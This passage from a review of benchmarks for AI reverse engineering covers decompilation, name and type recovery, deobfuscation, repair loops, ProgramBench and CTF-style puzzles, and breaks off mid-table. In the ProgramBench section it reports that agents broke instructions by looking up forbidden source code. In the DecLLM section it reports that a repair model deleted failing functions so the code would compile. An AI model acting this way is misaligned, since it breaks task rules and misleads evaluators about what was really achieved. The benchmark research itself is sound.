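Another objection comes from the theory of computation. Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Behaving the same as a given function is one such property, so no equivalence checker can decide every case correctly.

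No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Given any program P, one function can run P and then return 0, while another returns 0 immediately. The two functions are equivalent only if P eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tester could try every case, but the number of cases quickly becomes too large. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

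Human analysts don't have a general method either, and they don't need one because each job concerns a particular program. *Faultless* proved equivalence for more than half of the equivalent pairs of original and decompiled functions in unoptimised code, and for 43–45% at higher optimisation levels. A byte match makes such a proof unnecessary, since identical instructions in the same setting behave identically. AI also doesn't have to be perfect to beat existing tools. Yang and Nagy note in *BIN2WRONG* that conventional decompilers often produce code with the wrong behaviour, and analysts have relied on them for decades.

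### The theory of obfuscation

Theorists have also asked whether a program can be made permanently unreadable. Under one demanding standard, someone holding the obfuscated code should be able to work out nothing more, in a reasonable time, than someone who can only feed the program inputs and see its outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proves that no method can meet this standard for every program. The proof constructs programs that reveal a secret when they receive working code for themselves as input. Anyone who has the code can get the secret this way, however scrambled the code is, but someone limited to inputs and outputs can't.

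The result rules out a universal method of protection, and its proof uses artificial programs. It doesn't show that every protection must eventually fail, though it is sometimes read that way. Some secrets can stay hidden from everybody. For example, a program can check a long random password by storing only its cryptographic hash, a scrambled value that is impractical to reverse, so neither a person nor a machine can read the password out of the binary. Theory doesn't settle the many cases in between, which include most commercial protection. In those cases, success depends on the analyst's effort and ability.

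The limits of current models can be mistaken for theoretical limits. Tan, Luo and colleagues found in 2024 that neither their models nor Ghidra could effectively decompile obfuscated code. A year later, Tan, Tian and colleagues cited this result as showing that obfuscation made effective decompilation impossible. The 2024 experiment couldn't show that, because it only tested models of up to 33 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. By 2026, the strongest models were solving many of the protected programs in SRE-Bench.

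### Real targets have no answer key

The most serious objection is that, in practice, a malware analyst has no source code, test suite or hidden grader, and so can't check answers in the way that makes benchmarks and training easy.

The binary itself can serve as a reference, which partly answers this objection. *Revisiting Re-executability* proposes searching, without relying on supplied tests, for inputs on which the original and the decompiled version behave differently. jmason.ie's *Your binary is no longer safe* (2026) describes a programmer who used Claude to rewrite an old multiplayer text game in Rust. The programmer ran the original in an emulator with simulated inputs and outputs and compared it with the new version. For old software that someone wants to replace, this kind of comparison may be nearly as good as having an answer key.

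Checking an answer by running the binary works less well when the binary is hard to run, like the camera firmware that a participant in Votipka and colleagues' study chose to read instead. The check also works only for a rewritten program, while an incident responder usually wants an explanation, such as that a program sends out passwords and does nothing else harmful. Running the binary can confirm that it sends out passwords, but can't easily confirm that it does nothing else harmful, because it may behave differently on a date or a machine that nobody tried. A model may carry over skill from checked training problems to unchecked real ones, as people do, but its users then need some other reason to trust the answer.

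### Predictions

If automatic checking drives progress, AI's advantage over people should be largest in work such as byte matching and rebuilding file formats, and smallest in explaining what a program is for. If models surpassed experts at explanation while still lagging behind them at byte matching, that would be evidence against the argument.

Scores should also rise when a model reasons for longer or makes more attempts. Pass@k can never fall as *k* grows, so the size of the increase is more informative than its direction. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from another try. Giving a model longer to reason on a single attempt is also a useful test, because patience would be a poor explanation for good results if extra time made little difference.

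Obstacles that mainly add repetitive work should hinder machines less than people. Static linking and optimisation are mostly of this kind, and persistence and wide recall should help with both. There is less reason to expect an advantage with stripped symbols, because stripping removes information, or with an unfamiliar protection, which may require a new idea. SRE-Bench can measure how much each obstacle hinders a model, but measuring the effect on people would require experts to work on the same binaries.

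## Tests of single steps: names, types, summaries and obfuscated code

Many benchmarks test one step of an analyst's work at a time. A researcher gives a model a function's disassembled or decompiled code and asks for one thing, such as the function's name, the types of its variables or a summary of what it does. The model usually gets one try and no tools.

Most of the published results come from older models, and none of the scores in the four main benchmarks are for the models of autumn 2026. The newest models tested in those benchmarks are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, and several others date from 2023.

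### Six kinds of question

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew the 1,000 questions in *BinMetric* from 20 popular open-source C projects, including SQLite, FFmpeg and OpenSSL. They compiled each project for desktop processors with its default settings, stripped the symbols and ran the result through IDA. They used debugging information from the compiler to match each piece of compiled code to its source function. They then tested 12 models, the strongest of which was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and showed each model one worked example before each question.

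| Task | Questions | Measure | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a function call from disassembly | 70 | word overlap | 5% | 10% |
| Turn disassembly into C | 250 | code similarity | 22% | 26% |
| Recover a function's name, parameters and return type | 250 | word overlap | 19% | 28% |
| Summarise a function | 250 | word overlap | 23% | 28% |
| Pick the type of algorithm from a list | 80 | accuracy | 53% | 84% |
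| Write assembly code from a description | 100 | passes tests | under 1% | 4% |

GPT-4 had the best score for calls, C code and algorithms. It could usually identify the type of algorithm, but it rarely reproduced the details of a call. The algorithm questions may overstate the models' ability because they came from a public collection of textbook algorithms. Shang and colleagues searched Google for the decompiled code and removed exact matches, but a model could still have trained on the original source.

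The overlap scores are harder to interpret. They measure how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference text, so a score of 28% doesn't mean that 28% of the summaries were right. A correct summary loses points if its wording differs from the reference. Fewer than a fifth of the functions had comments from their programmers, so ChatGPT wrote the references from the source code and people checked them. GPT-4 scored below average on two of the three overlap measures for summaries, although it was the best model at recognising algorithms. It may have understood the functions well but described them in different words from the references.

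### A good name with a score of zero

Suppose three models each propose a name for `check_load`, the function that adds up sensor readings and ends the program if the total is too high. The table shows how each name would score under three common rules.

| Proposed name | Exact match | Shared words | Shared words or synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_load` | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| `validate_total` | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
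| `load_config` | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns give F1 scores. Precision (*P*) is the share of the proposed words that are correct, recall (*R*) is the share of the original words that the model found, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For `verify_load`, precision and recall are both one half under the shared-words rule, so F1 is 0.5. The last column assumes a dictionary that pairs "verify" and "validate" with "check".

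Exact matching gives the two sensible names the same score as `load_config`, which would suit a function that reads settings. Counting shared words is hardly better here, because `load_config` scores for "load" even though it uses the word in a different sense. `validate_total` is probably the most defensible answer, since nothing in the function shows that the numbers are loads, but it scores zero under both rules.

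The benchmarks handle this differently. Shang and colleagues score the whole first line of a function by word overlap, so a bad name loses only part of the mark, but they give no credit for synonyms. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) counts shared words and reports exact matches separately, ignoring capitals and underscores. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses CodeWordNet, which measures how close two words are in programmers' usage.

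Synonym scoring can also be too generous. In an example from Won and colleagues, the original name is `extract_trim_name` and the model proposes `get_file_name`. They accept "get" for "extract", match "name" exactly and count "trim" as missing, but don't count "file" as wrong, which gives 0.8. Counting "file" as wrong would lower the score to 0.67, and the shared-words rule would give 0.33.

People would also do badly under exact matching. Won and colleagues cite a study by Feitelson and colleagues in which two developers had a 6.9% chance of choosing the same name for the same function. A model that matches 7% of names exactly may therefore be closer to human performance than it seems.

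### Names and types from 96 projects

Won and colleagues built REBench from 96 C and C++ projects that earlier researchers had used separately. They compiled the projects for up to four processor types at four optimisation levels, then removed duplicates and any function with fewer than ten lines of decompiled code.

Their main technical problem was finding the right answer for each variable. If a programmer groups three values in a record, a decompiler working on a stripped binary may show them as three unrelated variables, and matching these to the source one by one would fail. Giving the model a version decompiled with symbols would make the task too easy, because the record would already be intact.

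Won and colleagues therefore compile each program twice, with and without symbols. They decompile the version with symbols and record which variable occupies each byte of the stack, the memory where a function keeps its local variables. A four-byte integer called `total` gets four entries, each with its name and type. They then decompile the stripped version, replace its variables with placeholders such as `VAR1`, and look up each one's stack position in the record. The model is given only the stripped version, but the grader has a record of which original variable each fragment belonged to.

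Won and colleagues tested seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, with 13 to 15 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on functions from the same collection. The best F1 score for function names was 0.38 on 32-bit desktop code, 0.16 on 64-bit desktop code, 0.13 on ARM and 0.07 on MIPS, a processor type found in many routers. The best score for variable names was 0.24. No model scored above 0.06 on types, which had to match exactly. They justify this rule by noting that signed and unsigned integers behave differently when they overflow.

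Some of these failures had little to do with understanding code. Models left out names they had been asked for, or reasoned until they hit the output limit and never gave an answer. Models were also sensitive to the decompiler. On firmware, one model's F1 score for variable names fell from 0.20 to 0.02 when the code came from IDA instead of Ghidra, whose output it had been trained on. The same model scored 0.38 on 32-bit code and 0.15 on 64-bit code, a suspicious gap because the two sets came largely from the same projects. Near-duplicates shared by the training and test functions could produce it, and Won and colleagues acknowledge that their deduplication can miss functions that do the same thing but look different.

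In the study, small models did poorly at this task even after extra training. Won and colleagues left out larger commercial models, so the results are little guide to the strongest systems, even those available at the time.

### Names from stronger models

Koller and Schmidt tested larger models on a much smaller set of programs. They wrote 15 C programs containing 226 functions, compiled them at four optimisation levels and decompiled the stripped versions with Ghidra. Their most reliable group included only functions that passed eight checks, such as matching a single source function and causing no serious decompiler errors. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each proposed three names per function in order of preference.

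The average F1 score for a model's first choice was between 0.18 and 0.29, and more than half of the first choices shared no word with the original. Exact matches ranged from 1.9% to 7.1%. The models largely had trouble with the same functions, so Koller and Schmidt infer that the difficulty comes mostly from how little information the decompiled code contains.

They also checked how many good synonyms they had marked as wrong. One model, for example, had proposed "matrix multiplication" for a function called "mat multiply" and scored zero. They ran all 4,837 answers through a language model that measures similarity of meaning, and estimated that about one in seven of the zero-scoring names was suitable. As a group, the rest were no closer in meaning to the originals than randomly paired names.

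Synonyms therefore explain only a small part of the low scores. But a name can describe the code correctly even if its meaning is far from the original's. For example, `exit_if_sum_too_high` describes the behavior of a function that the programmer named `check_load`, after its purpose. A score based on similarity of meaning can't distinguish such a name from a misunderstanding.

When a model made three guesses, the best of them was better than the first in 14% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. Koller and Schmidt tried two automatic ways of picking the best guess, and neither improved on the model's first choice. An analyst who knows the rest of the program might do better.

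When Koller and Schmidt compared the same functions at the lowest and highest optimisation levels, they found no reliable evidence that optimisation had made them harder to name. The average scores at the two levels cover different sets of functions, because the compiler had merged or removed some of them. Only 132 could still be tested at the highest level, compared with 220 at the lowest, and those 132 were not a random sample. In REBench, scores for function names in 64-bit code were also no worse at higher optimisation levels, but scores for variable names fell from about 0.2 to 0.06 for the better models as soon as the compiler began to optimise.

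### Types that an agent can test

REBench found that types were harder to recover than names, although they ought to be easier. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) explains that a type has to fit the layout of the data in memory, which rules out most candidates, whereas almost any name is possible. Part of the explanation for REBench's result is that many types in real programs are records with their own names, so matching the type exactly also requires guessing a name correctly.

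*LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores the layout of a record separately from the names of its fields. It uses agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model and the newest in any of these studies. The agents guess the layout, run the function in an emulator on inputs built from the guess, and revise it if the function doesn't use the data as expected. On RealType, an existing set of functions with known record types, they got 57.85% of layouts right. The figure fell to 16.70% when the field names also had to match character for character, so `readInput` was wrong if the programmer had written `read_input`.

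*From Heuristics to Transformers* (2026), a survey of type recovery, similarly reports that accuracy is high overall but that the individual members of records remain difficult to recover.

Without the emulator, the accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' agents on layouts fell from 57.85% to 19.28%, below the 23.40% of ReSym, an older system with a model specially trained for the task. On functions from Windows components, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 9.2%. Most of the agents' advantage therefore came from being able to test guesses, which the usual single-question benchmark doesn't allow. On average, testing took nearly seven minutes and cost about three cents per function.

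### Obfuscated code

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) introduces BinDeObfBench, which tests whether a model can make obfuscated code readable again. The researchers took 2,092 short C and C++ programs, each a solution to a different programming problem. They applied six common types of obfuscation, alone and in every combination (63 in all), for four processor types and four optimisation levels. They then sampled 500 functions for each configuration. The model receives the decompiled version of an obfuscated function and has to produce a clean one. The reference answer is the decompiler's output for the same function without obfuscation.

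The benchmark measures overlap with the reference text, similarity of meaning, simplicity, and the estimated effort needed to read the code. Decompiled code often doesn't compile, so the researchers couldn't test its behaviour by running it. Instead, they estimated similarity of meaning by combining a language model's judgement with a count of shared features such as function calls and return values.

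The researchers tested general models such as GPT-4o, two reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1), and two small models with specialist training. All date from 2025 or earlier. They conclude that reasoning ability and domain expertise matter more than size. With one type of obfuscation, ChatDEOB, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this task, had the highest score for meaning, at 78.24%. With all six types combined, its score fell to 58.30%, below DeepSeek-R1's 62.89%. Among the general models, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on code often beat one with 70 billion parameters.

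The comparison of model sizes is loose, because the models also differed in age, maker and training data. The measure of meaning is a bigger problem, because the obfuscated input already scores well on it. In one experiment, returning the input unchanged would have scored 71.65%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.72% without examples to imitate and 71.02% at best. When six types of obfuscation were tested separately, o1 scored below the unchanged input on all of them.

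The models did make the code much easier to read. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-R1 cut the estimated reading effort by two thirds. It is uncertain whether the simpler code still did the same thing, and a similarity score can't show that. The ranking under heavy obfuscation is some evidence that reasoning helps, but it is not strong, because the gap is under five points on this measure.

### Does an agent need these steps?

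An agent can understand a program without recovering the programmer's names or types. In SRE-Bench's decompressor tasks, for example, it makes no difference whether the agent calls the main function `unpack_block` or `sub_4021`. People may not depend much on names either, at least in programs as small as those in Mantovani and colleagues' experiment, where renaming had no significant link to performance.

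In BinDeObfBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.1% for meaning when the code had symbols and 69.7% when it didn't. Unchanged input scores about as well on this measure, so the two similar results do very little to prove the paper's claim that the model works out what code does without relying on names.

The main reason to test single steps is to find where a model goes wrong. If an agent fails to write a working decompressor, the result doesn't show whether it misread a data structure, missed a function or made an error in its own code. Jiang and colleagues could trace many wrong layouts to untested guesses because they scored layouts separately and then switched the emulator off. A whole-program score would have shown only that the agents did worse without the emulator.

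The objection is stronger for names than for layouts. An agent that mistakes an address field for a number will misread everything the program does with that field, and code it writes on that basis will probably fail. A wrong name does less harm to an agent that can go back to the instructions. It matters more when the reader is a person, such as an analyst who has to review a thousand functions by their labels.

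Naming scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can reverse engineer a program. None of the four benchmarks tests whether its scores predict success on a whole program. Comparing SRE-Bench scores with and without symbols is a more direct test of how much names matter.

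## Tests that run the recovered code

A decompiled function can have poor names and still work. Since 2024, researchers have built several benchmarks that test whether decompiled code works by compiling and running it, first for single functions and later for whole programs. In most of them, far more code compiles than behaves correctly.

### From source to test run

Tan, Luo and colleagues released Decompile-Eval, one of the first such tests, in March 2024 with their LLM4Decompile models. They started from HumanEval, OpenAI's public set of 164 short programming problems, each with a Python solution and assertions that a correct solution must satisfy. They translated the solutions and assertions into C.

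One problem is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model's test on this problem runs as follows:

1. The compiler GCC turns the C solution into a binary.
2. A disassembler turns the binary into a listing of instructions.
3. The model reads the listing and writes a C function.
4. GCC compiles that function together with the original assertions.
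5. The grader runs the result, and the model passes if every assertion holds.

An assertion might state that the answer is yes for the list 1.0, 2.0, 2.2 and a threshold of 0.5. On this problem, GPT-4o wrote plausible code that treated the list as a two-dimensional table, the kind of error only the last step reliably catches. Tan, Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure at four optimisation levels, from `-O0` (none) to `-O3` (aggressive), so the 164 problems gave 656 tests.

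In the first results, GPT-4's code compiled 90% of the time but passed the assertions only 14% of the time. The best LLM4Decompile models passed 21% of the time. DeepSeek-Coder, the open model they were built on, never passed.

A later version of the paper reported much higher scores. A model with 6.7 billion parameters passed 45% of the tests from the instructions alone. Models trained to revise Ghidra's output passed 53% at the same size and 64% at 22 billion parameters. Ghidra's unrevised output passed 20%. The 22-billion-parameter model passed 80% of the tests on unoptimised code and 58–60% at each of the three higher optimisation levels, so nearly all the drop came at the first of those levels.

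HumanEval is an easy target, though. Its solutions solve self-contained puzzles using simple types and standard libraries, and models may have seen them in training. The model that passed 45% on HumanEval passed 18% on ExeBench's functions, which come from real projects. Obfuscation also lowered the 53% score, to 5% with one basic type and 12% with another.

### Real functions put back into their programs

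To test decompilers on production code, Gao and colleagues took 23,400 functions from projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continually runs open-source programs on automatically generated inputs. They kept only functions that the stored inputs reached, extracted each one with the definitions it needed, and compiled it into its own small library for the decompilers to work on. They then recompiled the decompilers' output, put it back in the original program, and ran their branch-count check.

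The table gives averages over five optimisation settings for some of the systems compared. The two GPT models revised Hex-Rays's output, with three examples to imitate. MLM is a commercial model trained for decompilation.

| System | Recompiles | Same branch counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 25% |
| Ghidra | 41% | 28% |
| MLM | 32% | 20% |
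| LLM4Decompile | 26% | 16% |

Both GPT models made Hex-Rays's output less correct overall. GPT-4o-mini kept the recompilation rate up partly by accident. In one function, it replaced a call that Hex-Rays had only partly recovered with a call to `handle_xml_memory_error`, which doesn't exist. The compiler only warns about this when building a library, but the call fails when the program runs. Other typical errors were made-up types, references to missing files, and parameters a model dropped because they looked unused.

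The ranking for readability was almost the reverse. Gao and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of outputs on 12 criteria, with access to the original source, and converted the wins into Elo ratings like those used in chess. MLM scored 1581 and Hex-Rays 1162. A gap that large normally means winning about 92% of comparisons, yet MLM's functions matched the original's behaviour less than half as often as Hex-Rays's did. The model's choices agreed well with those of two human experts, but on only 30 samples. They also don't show whether an analyst would draw correct conclusions from the more readable version.

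Optimisation reduced correctness here too. Hex-Rays scored 52.3% at `-O0` and 36.1% at `-O3`, a relative drop of about 31%. Gao and colleagues give the drop as 36.11% in their introduction, but that appears to be the `-O3` score.

Branch counts are a good check on side effects, but they miss some errors. For example, a function that stores a wrong number passes if no later branch depends on that number. Gao and colleagues didn't give the models the projects' type definitions or the compiler's error messages, and suggest providing both as improvements.

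### Newer code without tests

Tan, Tian and colleagues addressed two other weaknesses, low-quality training data and contamination. They cut Decompile-Bench from 100 million compiled functions to 2 million pairs, discarding 45% as code from outside the project, about 20% as duplicates within one binary, and 32% as near-duplicates across binaries.

The filtering affected the results. They further trained a small LLM4Decompile model on 200,000 pairs, either raw or filtered, and tested it on HumanEval and on MBPP, another public set of short programming problems.

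| Code tested | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model before further training | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Model trained on raw pairs | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| Model trained on filtered pairs | 20.9% | 24.9% |
| IDA's output, unrevised | 18.2% | 24.5% |

Tan, Tian and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20%, but this is relative to the model's starting score. The gain was less than five percentage points, which put the model just above IDA. Scores depend heavily on how researchers prepare the test. The same starting model averaged 27% on HumanEval in the 2024 paper, and Ghidra 20%, compared with 14% here. The newer set includes C++ as well as C, which may explain part of the difference.

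To deal with contamination, the benchmark also includes functions from projects created in 2025. But it scores these only for readability and similarity to the source text and never runs them, presumably because functions in real projects seldom come with their own tests. The part of the benchmark that best guards against contamination therefore can't show whether the recovered code works.

The newly trained model's average similarity score fell from 46% on HumanEval to 30% on the 2025 projects, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 36% to 19%, while Ghidra's stayed at about 19%. The models may have memorised HumanEval's puzzles, or they may find it harder to guess names and types in real software, which Ghidra doesn't attempt in the same way. Either would produce this pattern, so similarity scores can't show which is responsible.

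### Repair loops

*DecLLM* (Wong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to repair decompiled code. IDA decompiles the program, and a compiler tries to build the result. If the build fails, the model receives the error messages and revises the code. Once the code compiles, the system runs it on test inputs with a memory checker, which reports where the program accesses memory it shouldn't. The model then receives either that report or the difference between the expected and actual output. It can make up to 15 revisions.

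An example on DecLLM's project page shows why the second stage helps. The decompiler had failed to work out an array's length, so the model guessed 1,024 to make the code compile. It did, but on some inputs the program ran past the end of the array. The memory checker reported where this happened, and the model fixed the error.

Wong and colleagues tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 300 programs from coding contests, which averaged about 113 lines. A program counted as a success only if it passed all its tests. Hand-written repair rules fixed 8%. With GPT-4, the loop reached 40% after one request, 67% after five and 78% after 15. With GPT-3.5, it ended at 74%, so the feedback made more difference than the choice between these two models.

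A simpler loop, without the memory checker or a check for deleted functions, reached only 45%. The model often removed a function that was causing errors, which could let the rest of the program compile, but the simpler loop never repaired a program after such a deletion.

For a more realistic test, they used 108 command-line utilities from GNU Coreutils, a standard part of Linux systems. These were too long for the models to handle at once, so the system repaired them function by function. With GPT-4, 76 of the 108 compiled and 60 passed all their tests. Of the other 16 that compiled, 13 crashed and three gave wrong results. Two earlier language-model systems, including LLM4Decompile, couldn't get any to compile.

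Wong and colleagues summarise these results as a success rate of about 70% on code that previously wouldn't compile, but that figure mixes two standards. Contest programs had to pass every test to count as successes, whereas the 70% for Coreutils (76 of 108) includes every program that compiled. 56% of the Coreutils programs passed every test.

There are other reasons for caution. The same tests guided the repairs and determined the score, so code that worked only on those inputs could have scored well. Fuzzing the contest programs found only three more discrepancies, so this probably didn't affect the score much. Wong and colleagues also left the symbols in the Coreutils binaries, and they excluded contest programs that were too long for the models or had certain decompiler errors.

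For a human comparison, they cite a study by Mantovani and colleagues, in which experienced analysts took between 90 minutes and eight hours to fix a decompiler's output by hand. The programs were different, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the labour a loop could save.

Loops of this kind were slow to spread. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) still describes single-pass generation as the dominant approach.

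### Programs that compile but don't work

In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the code that compiles after repair also works. They assembled 240 test functions in eight source files and compiled each file in 80 ways, varying the compiler, optimisation, processor type and debugging information. Each of the 640 binaries is a small program that calls its functions and prints the results. Five conventional decompilers processed the binaries, and three language models each had up to 50 rounds to make the output compile and link.

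IDA was the strongest decompiler overall. When the model GLM-4.7 repaired its output, the numbers fell as follows:

| Stage | Binaries |
|---|---|
| Original programs | 640 |
| Compiled and linked after repair | 445 |
| Printed at least some of the original's results | 132 |
| Printed all of them | 15 |

The paper's headline figures are easy to misread. The 1.2% rate for exact matches covers all five decompilers, while IDA's own rate was 3.4% of the programs that compiled. For the best pair, IDA with Qwen3.5-Plus, the paper reports a 22.3% rate of at least partial agreement and describes it as a share of the programs that compiled. But the corresponding 20.6% for GLM-4.7 is 132 out of all 640 programs. Among programs that compiled, the rate for GLM-4.7 was about 30%.

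An exact match is also hard to achieve because a file contains 30 functions on average. A system that got each function right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 30 right only 4% of the time. But most of the rebuilt programs did not reach even partial agreement, for which one correct result can be enough.

Liu, Huang and colleagues examined a sample of 60 failures by hand and found that wrong types were the most common cause. One test function checks five numbers in turn and reports the first that isn't positive. The decompiler Angr produced a readable version but declared the numbers as unsigned, so its code treated negative values as very large positive ones. Ghidra's version was correct, though it included the confusing expression `(0 < e) + 4`. In the machine controller, Angr's mistake would turn a total of −2,000 into about 4.3 billion, and the program would stop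 the machine.

Aggressive optimisation made the output least readable but most likely to work, which conflicts with Gao and colleagues' findings. The rate of at least partial agreement was 8.6% at `-O0` and 16.0% or 24.8% at `-O3`, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. This may be because the test programs call their functions with fixed inputs, so an optimising compiler can work out some of the answers in advance and store them as constants, which are easy to recover. Functions in real programs mostly receive inputs that the compiler can't predict.

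Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that better decompilers would help more than better repair models. With one model, changing the decompiler raised the rate of partial or better agreement from 1.1% to 22.3%. With the IDA decompiler, changing the model raised it only from 13.9% to 22.3%. They add that no repair model can make up for the loss of certain information, such as the tables that C++ programs use to choose between functions at run time.

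That last claim is broader than the experiment supports. The models saw only the decompiled code and the compiler and linker errors. They couldn't look at the original instructions or learn that a rebuilt program had printed the wrong answer. Wong and colleagues found that feedback from running the code helped considerably. An agent with a disassembler could also recover information that the decompiler had left out.

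### Rebuilding a program without reading it

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) instead rules out decompilation. An agent receives a compiled open-source program and its user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes but can't read the file, so disassemblers and string searches fail. It can use any programming language but has no internet access. According to the benchmark's FAQ, the aim is to measure how well models build software from scratch, rather than how well they patch together decompiled code.

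The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter and the video converter FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of source code. An agent with access to the source wrote the hidden tests by running each program on many inputs and recording what the program did. There is a median of 770 tests per program.

At launch on 6 May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs, or 3% of the tasks. Some models stopped well short of the limit of 1,000 steps and six hours per task. GPT-5.4, for example, made 16 calls on average, at a cost of 33 cents. Its result probably reflects stopping early as much as limited ability.

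Six days later, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported the first complete success. GPT-5.5 solved the task at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. On its *ProgramBench* page, the company Mercor gives a top score of 4.3% on 100 tasks. That isn't a whole number of tasks, so it is presumably an average over several runs, and it may not be comparable with the original results. The entry in Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* database, which covers 12 models, classes the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that scores can still rise.

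The all-or-nothing score makes progress hard to see. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. At 99%, it would almost never pass them all. The share of tests passed is a less strict measure, but Yang and colleagues warn that it doesn't reliably track how much of a program works, and that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

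A fairness audit found no tests that relied on an option missing from the documentation, and an agent can discover any expected result by running the original program with the same input. The tests also executed about as much of the code as the developers' own tests did. They covered 82% of the lines in the data tool jq but only 62% in PHP, so passing them all would still leave much of PHP's behaviour unchecked.

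Since the programs are public, a model might have memorised parts of their source code. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this by making the models use a different language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for two Claude Opus models but rose slightly for all three GPT models, so it's still unclear how much memorisation contributes. Internet access was a clearer problem. When the researchers allowed it, a panel of language models flagged between 20% and 36% of runs by the three stronger models as cheating, mostly for looking up the source code, which the instructions had forbidden.

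### Functions and whole programs

High scores on individual functions don't mean the whole program works. In Liu, Huang and colleagues' experiment with GLM-4.7, 91% of the function calls they could compare in Angr's rebuilt programs had matching inputs and outputs, but only 9% of those programs printed any of the right results. One reason is that the 91% leaves out the most serious failures, since only just over half of the rebuilt programs ran far enough to yield any calls to compare.

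Another reason is that functions have to agree with each other. Suppose a recovered function in the machine controller stores the sensor readings as four-byte numbers, while the recovered `check_load` expects eight-byte ones. Each could pass its own tests if the test lists used the number size it expected, but together they would produce wrong totals. Only a test of the combined program, or of each function inside the original program, would catch this.

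Function tests, like tests of single steps, are better for finding a system's weaknesses because they produce thousands of results, which researchers can sort by optimisation level or type of code. It is much harder to tell why an attempt to rebuild FFmpeg failed, and on ProgramBench even a success wouldn't show that the agent can read machine code.

Low whole-program scores don't show that models are worse than people either. A programmer would have to write 24 lines a minute to reproduce the median ProgramBench program at its original length within six hours. Human analysts seldom try to recover a whole program, and those Votipka and colleagues interviewed concentrated on the parts relevant to their question. An agent that couldn't rebuild a camera's firmware might still work out where the camera sends its pictures.

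## Small puzzles solved from start to finish

In many tests of reverse engineering, an agent gets a binary and a set of tools, and has to find one answer, such as a password, that the program or a grader will accept. It doesn't have to rebuild the whole program, but it must do every step itself, from finding the relevant code to submitting the answer. The programs are typically only tens or hundreds of lines long.

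### Puzzles from contests

The first tests of this kind reused CTF challenges. Two of the best-known collections, NYU CTF Bench (2024) and Cybench (2025), cover security skills in general, so reverse engineering is only one of several categories. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 51 reverse engineering challenges in NYU CTF Bench and six in Cybench.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are easy to grade because a submitted answer either matches the hidden string, called the flag, or doesn't. But players often publish their solutions after a contest, so the answer may be in a model's training data.

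Benkraouda and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first gave models only the written description of each challenge, with no files or tools, and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for two of 27 challenges (7.4%) from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. For 25.9% of the 27, its answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. On 61 challenges from the NYU collection (ten more than Chen and colleagues counted), no model produced a complete flag, and at most 3.3% of answers overlapped in this way. Four matching characters are weak evidence that a model memorized the flag, since a flag often spells out a phrase about the puzzle that a model could partly guess, but the two complete flags are much harder to explain by guessing.

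Benkraouda and colleagues then renamed the challenges each model had already solved and reran the agents. Opus 4.7 again solved 92% of its NYU challenges, GPT-5.3 Codex 81% and GPT-5 70%. Rewording the descriptions had a similar effect. They conclude that agents rely partly on names and descriptions but that most of their solutions come from real analysis. It's unclear how much of the drop came from the changes, because an agent may fail a challenge it solved before anyway, and they report no second run of the unchanged challenges. The numbers are also small. GPT-5.3 Codex had solved about 16 of the NYU challenges, so its drop to 81% amounts to three challenges.

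### Five minutes per binary

New puzzles have no published solutions, at least at first. David and Gervais (2026) built *CrackMeBench* from crackmes, which are small programs written as reverse engineering exercises. A typical one asks for a password and reports whether it is right. The benchmark has eight public crackmes and 12 that they generated from their own templates in C, Rust and Go. An agent gets five minutes and up to three submissions for each program, in an isolated environment with no internet access.

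One generated task gives the agent a stripped binary of about 14 kilobytes, built from 33 lines of C. The program takes a username and a serial number, calculates the correct serial number for that username, and accepts or rejects the one entered. The agent has to submit a script that prints the right serial number for any username. A grader outside the agent's environment runs the script on hidden usernames and checks the results against the original program's validation routine. A script that stores one working example will fail, and altering the program to accept everything doesn't count.

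Two other tasks use the same format in Rust and Go. Their source code is about as short, but the binaries are far larger because they include a lot of each language's standard support code.

| Version | Source lines | Binary size | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
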